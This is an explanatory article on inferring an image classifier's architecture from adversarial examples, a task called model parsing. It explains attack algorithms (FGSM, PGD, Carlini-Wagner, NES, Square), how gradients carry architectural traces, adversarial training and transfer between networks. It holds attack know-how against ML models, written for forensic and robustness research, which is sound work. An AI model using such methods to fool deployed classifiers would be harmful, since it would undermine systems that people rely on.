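# Inferring a victim model's architecture from adversarial examples

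## What is being inferred, and from what

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In image classification, the setting here, the altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person, but the model puts it in a different class after classifying the original correctly. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. To find a change that works, the attacker normally takes a particular model, measures how its output responds to small changes in the image, and uses those measurements to construct the alteration. Someone who later finds the altered image usually doesn't have the model used to make it.

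How much could such a person work out about the model? Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, put this question to image classifiers, and trained a network to answer it on attacks against 135 of them. They write the alteration as

$$\delta = \mathcal{A}(x, \theta, \epsilon),$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\theta$ the parameters of the model, $\epsilon$ a limit on size and $\mathcal{A}$ the attack algorithm. Plainly $\theta$ goes into the calculation. Whether anything about $\theta$ comes out again, in a form that a second network can read from a single image, only experiments can settle. Yao and colleagues tried to recover four attributes: the architecture, the kernel size (the width of the small filters that the network slides across the image), the activation function (the nonlinear step after each layer) and the weight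 sparsity (the share of weights set to zero).

The victim model is the model whose gradients or outputs the attacker used to create the adversarial examples. Model parsing is predicting the victim model's attributes from adversarial examples alone, and the classifier that makes the prediction is called a parser.

"The architecture" can mean an architecture family, a specific design, or a network instance, and the difficulty of the task depends on which is meant. A family is a group of designs built on one principle, such as ResNet. ResNet18 is one design in that family. An instance is a single trained network with its own weights, so retraining ResNet18 from a new random seed produces another instance. A parser that can recognise twenty particular networks may not have learned what ResNets have in common.

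### The perturbation and its size

Each image is represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$, an adversarial example $x'$ is any valid image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ for which the classifier scores some class other than $c$ highest. The perturbation is the difference between the two images, $\delta = x' - x$.

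Two measures of distance matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each value separately and lets the attacker change all of them. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a common choice, no colour value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across the image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and 3,072 colour values. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, spread evenly over the same image, allows a little over two steps per value.

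Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation of why such small changes work. They start from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. For example, an image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If the weights average 0.01 in magnitude, changing every value this way by one step in 255 raises the output by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its contributions cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same method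 to work.

An attacker can use the input gradient of a deep network to decide how to change an image, as they would use the weights of a linear model. This gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, is the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the input $x$, where $L$ measures how badly the model with weights $\theta$ does on the correct label $y$. It has one number for each colour value in the image. The number's sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss, and its magnitude shows how steeply. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase it.

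Someone who has only the image file has a rounded version of the perturbation, because attack algorithms treat pixel values as continuous, whereas an ordinary file stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that rounding rarely matters for a coarse attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$, but they could not ignore it for their own much smaller perturbations. In one extreme case they fooled a network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

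### Seven ways to compute it

Yao and colleagues used seven attack algorithms that need very different levels of access to the victim model. Some are white-box attacks, which need the model's gradients and therefore, in practice, access to the whole network. Others are black-box attacks, which need only the model's outputs for submitted images.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the simplest. It computes the input gradient once, keeps only the signs, and moves every value by the full allowance:

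$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, this single step pushed the error rate of one convolutional network to 87.15%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each iteration is

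$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result back inside the size limit whenever a step has overshot it. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit. PGD is old by the standards of the field but not obsolete: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack.

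When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starts on the same image and network, the runs reached nearly the same loss, but at widely separated points, with angles close to 90° between them. One network and one image therefore yield many perturbations that barely resemble one another value by value. A parser cannot match these perturbations against a stored template for each model, so it has to find texture or statistics that they share.

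The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, rather than maximising the loss within a fixed size limit. The $\ell_2$ version minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ compares the network's raw score for the attacker's target class with the highest score among the other classes. Once the target class leads by a chosen margin, $f$ stops decreasing. The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. Because there is no fixed size limit, the size of the perturbation varies from image to image.

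AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks and runs without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, and the fourth is the Square attack described below. AutoAttack therefore mixes white-box and black-box methods, though Yao and colleagues describe the adaptive PGD as its main attack.

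NES (natural evolution strategies) and ZO-signSGD (zeroth-order sign gradient descent) use queries to make a noisy estimate of the input gradient, which PGD computes exactly. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses NES. The attacker makes many variants of the image by adding a different small random pattern to each, submits them to the model, and averages the patterns, weighting each by the score its variant received. This average approximates the input gradient, and the attacker uses it to take PGD steps. ZO-signSGD instead steps along the sign of its estimate. The two methods are closely related. Yao and colleagues distinguish them by their gradient estimators, while *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) treats the NES attack as a projected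 version of ZO-signSGD.

The Square attack, introduced by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues in *Square Attack* (2019), uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. At each step it proposes a change to the colours in a randomly placed square, queries the model for its scores, and keeps the change if it helped. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The model affects only which changes are kept. The blocky look of the result comes from the algorithm, so perturbations computed on a ResNet and on a VGG will both consist of squares. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the attack's designers chose squares partly with convolutional filters in general in mind.

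### ResNet, VGG and Inception

All three families are convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. VGG is the simplest, a single sequence of layers with 3-by-3 filters, with pooling steps in between that shrink the image and a few fully connected layers at the end. ResNet groups its layers into blocks and adds each block's input to its output through a shortcut, so both the forward signal and the backward gradient can bypass the filters. Inception runs filters of several sizes side by side on the same input and stacks their outputs. The first Inception network was GoogLeNet, on which Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated FGSM. Carlini and Wagner attacked a later one, Inception v3. The numbers in names such as ResNet18 and VGG13 are the number of layers.

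The attack algorithms need no adjustment for different architectures. Carlini and Wagner remark in a footnote that the architecture does not affect their attacks, meaning that the same procedure runs on simple networks and on ResNet or Inception. This helps with model parsing because, if an investigator holds the algorithm, its settings and the images fixed, any systematic difference between perturbations from a ResNet and from a VGG must come from the networks. That difference may still come from how the networks were trained rather than from their design.

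### The victim is not always the target

Suppose an attacker wants to fool a VGG classifier behind a web service and cannot inspect it. She downloads a ResNet, runs PGD on it, and submits the resulting images to the service. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works because images that fool one network often fool another. The ResNet is the victim model, since its gradients shaped the perturbation, and the VGG is the target model, since it receives the images.

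The attacker calculated the perturbation without the VGG, so the perturbation can carry traces of the ResNet only. The correct answer for a parser is therefore "ResNet", even though the VGG is the system under attack. A small exception applies to whole collections of images. If the attacker keeps only the images that fooled the VGG, the VGG has influenced which images are in the collection, but not what any one of them contains.

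In a query attack such as NES or Square, the target is also the victim model, because the attacker computes the perturbation from the target's own outputs. The same is true when an attacker has full access to the target and runs PGD on it directly. Carlini and Wagner mention a different case, in which an attacker uses the target's outputs to train a substitute network, attacks the substitute, and transfers the result to the target. The victim model is then the substitute, whose architecture the attacker chose, even though the attacker also queried the target, perhaps thousands of times.

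The literature does not distinguish the two words consistently. Yao and colleagues introduce the victim model as the one the adversary "aims to compromise", but later define it as the model the attack comes from. Their discussion of transfer attacks makes sense only under the later definition.

### Who would want to know

An investigator who has collected adversarial images might use model parsing to help trace the tools behind them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a programme for this kind of work, Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED), which also funded Yao and colleagues. According to DARPA's *RED* page, the programme aims to recover the "toolchains" behind attacks automatically, whether the attack is a falsified video or a perturbed image, and to build databases of them, since the tools and processes behind an attack may help to identify the adversary.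 The victim model is one item in such a toolchain. It rarely reveals much on its own, since anybody can download a ResNet, but it could help to link one batch of attacks with another.

Someone who sees attacks on a hidden model, such as a commercial content filter, might instead hope to learn that model's design from them. This can work only if the victim and the target are the same model. With a transfer attack, they would learn the design of whatever network the attacker used, and they couldn't tell from the image which case applies. Yao and colleagues present their work as reverse engineering attacks found in the wild, not as a way to extract information from a hidden model.

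An investigator who can query a hidden model can choose the inputs, submit more as needed, and infer the design from the outputs, as Oh and colleagues did. In model parsing, which is less direct, the investigator has only images that someone else made for another purpose and may never have access to the victim model.

### The same phrase for image generators

Yao and colleagues took the term "model parsing" from work on image generators. In 2021 Asnani, Yin, Hassner and Liu used it for inferring a generator's hyperparameters (design and training choices such as the number of layers) from the images it produces. *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks* (Yao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) discusses both tasks, parsing generators as a response to deceptions aimed at people and parsing victim models as a response to deceptions aimed at machines. It also describes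 a later method for generators that models the dependencies among 37 such hyperparameters.

The two tasks differ in how directly the model produces the evidence. A generator computes every pixel of its picture, while a victim classifier only supplies the gradients or scores that an attack algorithm uses to perturb a camera photograph. Yao and colleagues therefore expect inferring the victim's architecture to be the harder task.

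*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) presents a method that uses only a picture to identify which generator made it. The method cuts the picture into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, classifies each patch with a small convolutional network of about six million parameters, and combines the results. On a benchmark of 25 generators, it names the right one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 4% for guessing and 62.0% for the best earlier method tested. On a second benchmark, of 27 generators whose pictures came from uncontrolled sources, it reaches 95.0%.

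These figures do not predict results for adversarial examples, partly because the link between classifier and perturbation is indirect. Another reason is that Livne and colleagues identify which known generator made a picture, and each of their classes is one particular model that appears in both the training and the test data. Their method mostly confuses models from the same family. On generators missing from the training data, it had the most trouble with fine-tuned variants of familiar models, which it confidently assigned to a related model it already knew.

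## How an architecture can leave traces in a perturbation

An architecture can affect a perturbation only through a chain of steps. A designer chooses the layers, and training sets their weights. The weights and the image determine the input gradient, an attack algorithm turns the gradient into a perturbation, and a file format stores the altered image. Each step either discards information about the design or adds unrelated information, and a parser can recover the design only if some sign of it remains after every step.

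Training strongly affects the perturbation because every instance of a design has its own weights, so a trace of ResNet18 itself has to come from something the layout imposes on almost any set of weights. The input gradient depends only on the function the network computes, not on how the layers compute it. If a VGG and a ResNet gave identical outputs for every possible image, their gradients would also be identical, and no parser could tell their perturbations apart. Model parsing therefore relies on different designs learning functions that differ in some regular way.

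### How structure enters the gradient

The chain rule shows where such regularities could come from. Write the network as a sequence of $K$ layers, with $h_0 = x$ as the image and $h_k$ as the output of layer $k$. The input gradient is then

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^\top J_2^\top \cdots J_K^\top \, \nabla_{h_K} L,$$

where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer $k$'s outputs with respect to its inputs. Each kind of layer contributes its own kind of matrix. A convolution spreads the gradient of each output back over the window of inputs that produced it, in proportion to the filter's weights. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, sends the whole gradient to the input that held that value and nothing to the others. In a ResNet block with a plain shortcut the matrix is $I + J_F$, where $J_F$ belongs to the filters and the identity matrix $I$ to the shortcut. An Inception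 block adds up the gradients from filters of several sizes.

Convolutions with a stride greater than 1 give the simplest example of a pattern that comes from layout. The stride is the distance the filter moves between one output and the next. Take a one-dimensional input and a filter of width 3 that moves two places at a time:

$$y_j = w_0 x_{2j} + w_1 x_{2j+1} + w_2 x_{2j+2}.$$

If $g_j$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $y_j$, the gradients at two neighbouring inputs are

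$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{2j}} = w_0 g_j + w_2 g_{j-1}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{2j+1}} = w_1 g_j.$$

Each input's gradient has one term for every window the input lies in, which makes two terms for even-numbered inputs and one for odd-numbered inputs. If the terms are independent and each has variance 1, the variance of the gradient alternates between 2 and 1 along the input. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a pixel lies in one, two or four windows depending on its position, and the gradient has a checkerboard texture that repeats every two pixels.

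Researchers first studied this effect in image generators. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the checkerboards in generated pictures to layers that enlarge an image by adding overlapping patches together. The backward pass through a strided convolution performs the same operation. *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features* (2020) lists it as a second cause of checkerboards and says it affects most common convolutional networks, including VGG and ResNet.

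The gradient can have a repeating pattern even without uneven overlap. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, give an example with a 2-by-2 filter and a stride of 2, so that every pixel of a 16-by-16 image lies in exactly one window. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the other is −1. The gradient of the summed output is then −1 at one pixel in every four and 1 at the rest. This pattern comes from the weights, and the stride repeats it across the image.

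Both examples are much simpler than a trained network. A real layer has dozens of filters, the terms it adds up are not independent, and later layers have already shaped the gradient that reaches it. The examples provide hypotheses about what a parser might detect, but measurements have to confirm them.

### What different designs should do

Yao and colleagues varied the kernel size between 3, 5 and 7. With a stride of 2, a kernel of width 5 covers inputs alternately three times and twice, and a kernel of width 7 covers them alternately four times and three times. Wider kernels should therefore leave a fainter alternation and spread each gradient over a larger area. With a stride of 1, coverage is even at every width, so only the spreading remains.

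Pooling should affect the perturbation because of how it distributes the gradient. Average pooling is a special case of strided convolution, as *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) points out. In the usual 2-by-2 form, its weights are equal and its windows do not overlap, so all four inputs in a window receive the same share of the gradient. Max-pooling passes the whole gradient to one of the four, and which one depends on the image. The resulting gradient should be much rougher and aligned with a grid of 2-by-2 blocks.

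The activation function multiplies the gradient by its own slope. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a slope of either 0 or 1, so it either blocks each part of the gradient or passes it unchanged. The slope of tanh varies smoothly and shrinks towards zero for large values of either sign. ELU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and a smoothly falling slope for negative ones. These differences should affect the texture of the gradient, but they impose no fixed grid. Weight sparsity should be even harder to detect, because removing individual weights does not move any of the windows. Yao and colleagues found sparsity the hardest of their four attributes to recover, but this is weak support for the explanation, since others would predict the same result.

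The three families differ in their first layers, at least in the standard versions for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that networks usually process at 224 by 224 pixels or more.

| Network | First layers | Windows of the first layer that contain a given pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7×7 convolution with stride 2, then 3×3 max-pooling with stride 2 | 9, 12 or 16 |
| VGG | one or two 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, then 2×2 max-pooling with stride 2 | 9 everywhere |
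| Inception-v3 | 3×3 convolution with stride 2, two 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, then 3×3 max-pooling with stride 2 | 1, 2 or 4 |

These counts exclude pixels at the edge of the image. Under the same independence assumption as before, the gradient's variance should be four times as high at the most-covered pixels as at the least-covered ones in Inception-v3, and about 1.8 times as high in ResNet. VGG's first layer should not produce this alternation in variance, though the max-pooling after it could still produce a blurred one.

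These predictions do not carry over to CIFAR-10, the source of most of the evidence on model parsing. A ResNet for such small images usually has no early max-pooling, and its first layer uses 3-by-3 filters with a stride of 1, the same filter size and stride as VGG's. Any difference in layout would have to come from deeper in the network, where ResNet shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions and VGG uses max-pooling. A parser that separates the two families on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on a different trace from one that separates them on ImageNet.

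### What measurements show

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine detail the gradients of image classifiers contain. They wanted to know why the input gradient, which people use as a map of the pixels important to a classifier's decision, looks noisy. They took the gradient's Fourier spectrum, which separates broad, slow variation across the image (low frequencies) from rapid variation between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies), and tracked it backwards through a ResNet50 and a VGG16.

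In both networks, the share of high frequencies jumped at each downsampling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed the same jumps as the trained one, and an untrained VGG16 differed only slightly from the trained one. This is the study's most useful result for model parsing, because it means the jumps must come from the architecture rather than from training, and should appear in any network with the same design.

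Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the high frequencies in both networks. In the ResNet50, the replacement also removed the strided convolutions, so that comparison cannot separate the effects of pooling and stride. VGG16 has no strided convolutions, so its result is easier to attribute to pooling. Reducing the stride of its max-pooling from 2 to 1 also lowered the high-frequency content, while raising it from 2 to 4 made little difference. Between downsampling steps, the other layers of the trained VGG16 smoothed the gradient as it passed back through them, whereas those of the ResNet50 left its spectrum roughly unchanged.

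Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the same texture by replacing each strided convolution after the first with a smoother form of downsampling, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. This reduced the total variation (the summed difference between neighbouring values) of the gradients at hidden layers by 8.2% in a ResNet50 and 11.1% in a ResNet34, while accuracy on ImageNet dropped by no more than 0.17 percentage points. Two networks can therefore agree on nearly all their predictions and still have gradients with visibly different textures, which a parser needs to distinguish their architectures.

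An attacker uses the gradient at the input, however, where the evidence for such traces is weaker. In ResNet34, Herdt and colleagues found strong checkerboards in the DeepLift maps for hidden layers, but they describe the maps at the input as smooth. DeepLift is related to the plain gradient but not identical to it, and a pattern too weak to see may still show up in a spectrum or be detected by a trained parser. A plausible reason for the smoothness is that ResNet's 7-by-7 first layer blurs the pattern. If so, much of the stride texture inside a ResNet never reaches the perturbation.

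One observation suggests that some traces of the architecture do reach the pixels. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes using gradient descent to reconstruct an image through a network, which, like an attack, changes pixels by following input gradients. The paper also compares each reconstruction with the original image using a second network. When the first network had strided convolutions, the reconstruction scored relatively better if the second network had them too. The reconstructed pixels apparently contained something specific to that way of downsampling. The paper notes an extreme case inside ResNet34 and ResNet50, where a 1-by-1 convolution with a stride of 2 passes gradients to only one position in four. Parallel filters in the same block supply gradients to the remaining positions.

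These experiments establish that layout affects the texture of gradients inside ResNet and VGG. The predictions in the table remain untested, because none of the experiments compares the input gradients of ResNet, VGG and Inception on the same images, and none includes Inception.

### What the attack and the file discard

The sign step in FGSM removes the alternation in the one-dimensional example, because values with variance 2 and values with variance 1 are all equally likely to be positive or negative, and each becomes $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The stride can still affect how often signs agree. If all three filter weights are 1 and the $g_j$ are independent and normally distributed, two even-numbered inputs two places apart share one of their two terms and their signs agree two-thirds of the time, while two odd-numbered inputs the same distance apart share no terms and their signs agree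 half the time. The pattern still repeats every two places, but a parser must compare pairs of values to detect it.

This surviving trace depends on the filters in a way the original did not. In a layer with many randomly weighted filters, the common terms would be positive for some filters and negative for others, so their effects would largely cancel. The signs still agree only if training gives the filters some shape in common. FGSM thus makes the parser depend more on what the network learned, which may vary from one instance to the next.

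PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit also uses gradient signs, but it adds them up over many steps. For example, if it takes ten steps of 1/255 within a limit of 8/255, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout ends at the limit, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign ends near where it began. The final values therefore reflect how stable each sign was, which can't be determined from a single FGSM step.

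Attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit preserve more of the gradient. The standard $\ell_2$ version of PGD divides the gradient by its overall length before each step, which discards the scale but keeps the relative sizes of its values. An alternation between variances of 1 and 2 therefore remains in the step. This may partly explain why, when Yao and colleagues gave their parser the exact perturbation, it did best on the $\ell_2$ versions of PGD and AutoAttack.

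NES and ZO-signSGD pose a difficulty because their gradient estimates are noisy. If an attacker tests ten random patterns on a CIFAR-10 image to estimate its 3,072-value gradient, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{10/3072}$, or 0.06, so the two are almost at right angles. Hundreds of such steps can still add up to a successful attack, because the small correct parts accumulate while the errors partly cancel. The errors that remain give the perturbation a good deal of randomness unrelated to any architecture.

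In the Square attack, each decision to keep or drop a random change supplies at most one bit of information about the victim model, so an attack that succeeds after 100 proposals supplies at most 100 bits. By contrast, an FGSM perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 signs, all computed from the gradient. In both cases, most of the information will concern the particular image and weights, and far less will concern the architecture.

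Saving the image affects these attacks unequally. If the clean image came from an ordinary file, an FGSM change of 8/255 is a whole number of steps and survives exactly in a lossless format such as PNG, except where a colour value is so close to black or white that the algorithm has to cut the change short. The CW perturbations that Yao and colleagues computed on CIFAR-10 have an average $\ell_2$ size of about 0.33, or roughly 1.5 steps per value if spread evenly. Rounding sets every change smaller than half a step to zero, which removes some of the fine gradation that makes $\ell_2$ attacks informative. JPEG compression should do more damage, because it stores fine detail most coarsely and a pattern that repeats every two pixels is the finest detail an image can hold. Resizing would change the period of the pattern or blur it away.

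### Adversarially trained victims

Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer computes attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked images correctly. Yao and colleagues applied it to 27 ResNet9 victim models that differed in kernel size, activation function and sparsity. They found these attributes much harder to recover from attacks on the resulting robust networks than from attacks on ordinary ones. The experiment used FGSM, PGD and CW attacks on CIFAR-10. Because every victim was a ResNet9, the result does not show directly that robust ResNets are hard to tell from robust VGGs.

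Their explanation is that robust networks have smaller input gradients. They measured the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, its overall length, on test images and found lower values for the robust networks, from which they infer that the gradients have too little power to distinguish one configuration from another. The measurement is sound, but for most of the attacks involved the inference doesn't follow. For any positive constant $c$,

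$$\operatorname{sign}(c \, \nabla_x L) = \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Dividing a network's loss by ten would reduce its gradient norm tenfold, but FGSM and every step of $\ell_\infty$ PGD would produce the same perturbation. The same is true of $\ell_2$ PGD, because it divides the gradient by its length, which cancels the factor of ten. The parser therefore cannot infer the gradient norm from perturbations made by any of these attacks.

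If $f$ is roughly linear near the image, the CW objective $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$ is smallest at $\delta = -\tfrac{c}{2}\nabla f$ until the attack reaches its margin. With $c$ fixed, a smaller gradient gives a smaller perturbation, and rounding or an imperfect estimate of $\delta$ would hide more of it. The perturbation's norm could therefore explain part of the CW result, but not the results for FGSM and PGD.

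Yao and colleagues also found that a parser trained on attacks against ordinary victims does badly on attacks against robust ones, and vice versa. This is further evidence against the norm as the explanation. If robust gradients were just scaled-down versions of ordinary ones, sign-based attacks would produce the same perturbations from both, and a parser trained on either kind would work on the other. Adversarial training must therefore change the gradient's pattern as well as its size.

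Robust networks may come to resemble one another. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) offer indirect evidence for this in *Defense That Attacks*, using transfer attacks on ImageNet. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and obtained an ordinary version of each. They then computed attacks on both versions of four small architectures and tested them on both versions of eight larger ones. Robust targets classified 48.09% of the images correctly when the attacks came from ordinary networks, but only 13.16% when they came from other robust networks. For ordinary targets, the same change of source lowered accuracy much less, from 32.88% to 26.58%.

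The much larger drop for robust targets suggests that robust networks have weaknesses in common. If attacks computed on robust networks were simply stronger, the drop should have been similar for both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues also compared attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that a classifier relies on. For an ostrich photograph, the robust version of one network emphasised the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. If robust networks of different designs all respond to the ostrich's outline, perturbations computed on them will tend to follow that outline.

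Neither the transfer results nor the maps measure the similarity between gradients. The attack was also unusual in that it followed gradients averaged over a series of darkened copies of the image and used a limit of 16/255, eight times the limit in the adversarial training. Awad and colleagues did not try to recover any attributes of the victims.

Adversarial training does not seem to remove the traces of layout either. When Herdt and colleagues smoothed a robust ResNet50, its total variation fell by 14.1%, compared with 8.2% for the ordinary ResNet50. The robust network's hidden layers still had the stride texture, which made up a larger part of the variation than in the ordinary network.

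Both findings could be true if, at the input, a strong component that follows the image's content masks a weaker one that reflects the network's design. The sign step would make this worse. If the two components are independent and normally distributed, the design component reverses the sign set by the content at 25% of values when they are equally strong, but at only about 3% when it is a tenth as strong. An $\ell_2$ attack would keep the design component at a tenth of the strength, and a parser with the exact perturbation might still detect it. If this explanation is right, adversarial training should harm parsing less for $\ell_2$ PGD than for FGSM. A more direct test would be to compute the gradients of Yao and colleagues' 27 robust networks and the 27 ordinary ones on the same images, and check whether the robust networks' gradients are more similar to one another.

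## What transfer between models says about those traces

Researchers have long measured how often an attack computed on one network fools another, and their results bear on model parsing, though most of them weren't studying it. If attacks computed on a ResNet fool other ResNets more often than they fool VGGs, the perturbations must contain something that ResNets are more sensitive to. If they fool every network equally often, the effective part of the perturbation is the same for all of them. Transfer rates reflect only what changes a target's prediction, but a parser can use any regularity in the pixels, including one that affects no classifier.

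### Transfer between ResNet, VGG and Inception

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet on 100 ImageNet images that all five classified correctly. Their main attack followed gradients with no size limit and changed colour values by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255 (root mean square), nearly three times the largest change possible with $\epsilon = 8/255$. They repeated it with much smaller steps and got changes of 1.2 to 1.6. The table averages their results over the three ResNets. Its last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two networks' input gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle.

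| Attack computed on → submitted to | Images misclassified, large perturbations | Images misclassified, small perturbations | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet → another ResNet | 81% | 12% | 0.03 |
| ResNet → VGG-16 | 80% | 7% | 0.02 |
| ResNet → GoogLeNet | 86% | 2% | 0.01 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet | 81% | 8% | 0.02 |
| VGG-16 → GoogLeNet | 95% | 16% | 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet → ResNet | 63% | 4% | 0.01 |
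| GoogLeNet → VGG-16 | 81% | 9% | 0.02 |

With large perturbations, attacks computed on VGG-16 fooled the ResNets as often as attacks computed on other ResNets did, so there is no sign of a ResNet family. Some of this success had little to do with gradients, because random noise of about the same size made GoogLeNet misclassify a third of the images. With small perturbations, attacks from a ResNet worked best on other ResNets, but the difference was a few images per pair of models.

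The networks' wrong answers show their family more clearly. When an image from a one-step attack on VGG-16 fooled two ResNets, they gave the same wrong answer in 24% to 35% of cases, compared with 13% to 15% for a ResNet and GoogLeNet. Liu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. When they computed these on one ResNet, the chosen class appeared in another ResNet's top five answers for 5% to 11% of images, but in VGG-16's or GoogLeNet's for only 1% to 3%.

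Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found a much sharper division. They tested every ordered pair of 18 ImageNet networks, using an iterated version of FGSM. The success rate was close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, within VGG, and within DenseNet (a family with even more shortcuts than ResNet). Rates between families were often much lower. The main exception was VGG, whose attacks transferred well to all the other networks. Su and colleagues suggest that this is because the other networks developed from VGG's plain convolutional design. Transfer in the other direction could be much weaker; attacks from Inception-v2, for example, worked poorly on VGG.

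The near-perfect rates came from attacks with a large perturbation limit, $\epsilon = 0.3$ (about 76 steps in 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1), although the pattern was similar at 0.1. Some of the networks also take images of different sizes, so Su and colleagues had to crop or pad the attacked images, which may have lowered some of the rates between families.

Inception is not on their list of families with near-perfect internal transfer. Its members vary in design, and the five they tested include Inception-ResNet-v2, which has ResNet's shortcuts. A parser may therefore find less in common among Inception networks than among ResNets or VGGs.

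*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, confirms that transfer across families is uneven. It computed more than a dozen gradient-based attacks on a single ResNet-50, with a limit of 16/255, but included no other ResNet among the targets, so it cannot compare transfer across families with transfer within one. Iterated FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images, Inception-v3 on 17.7% and four vision transformers on 7.5% to 15.7%. With GRA, one of the stronger attacks tested, the rates for VGG-16 and Inception-v3 rose to 84.6% and 81.9%. Transfer evidently depends on the attack algorithm as well as on the two networks, so a low rate between two families is not fixed by their designs.

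### Gradient alignment

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) relates transfer to three quantities: the size of the target's input gradient, how much the loss of the attacker's network varies with its training data, and the alignment between the two networks' input gradients. Gradient alignment bears most directly on inferring the target's architecture because it compares the two networks.

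A short calculation shows why alignment matters. Let $g_A$ be the input gradient of the network used to compute the attack and $g_B$ that of the target. If an attacker takes a step of length $\epsilon$ along $g_A$, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\epsilon \, \frac{g_A^\top g_B}{\|g_A\|_2} = \epsilon \, \|g_B\|_2 \cos(g_A, g_B).$$

A step along the target's own gradient would raise the target's loss by $\epsilon \|g_B\|_2$, the largest possible increase. The cosine between the two gradients is therefore the share of that increase the attacker keeps after transfer. A sign-based attack needs a slightly different formula, but the share is the same when the entries of the two gradients are jointly normal with mean zero.

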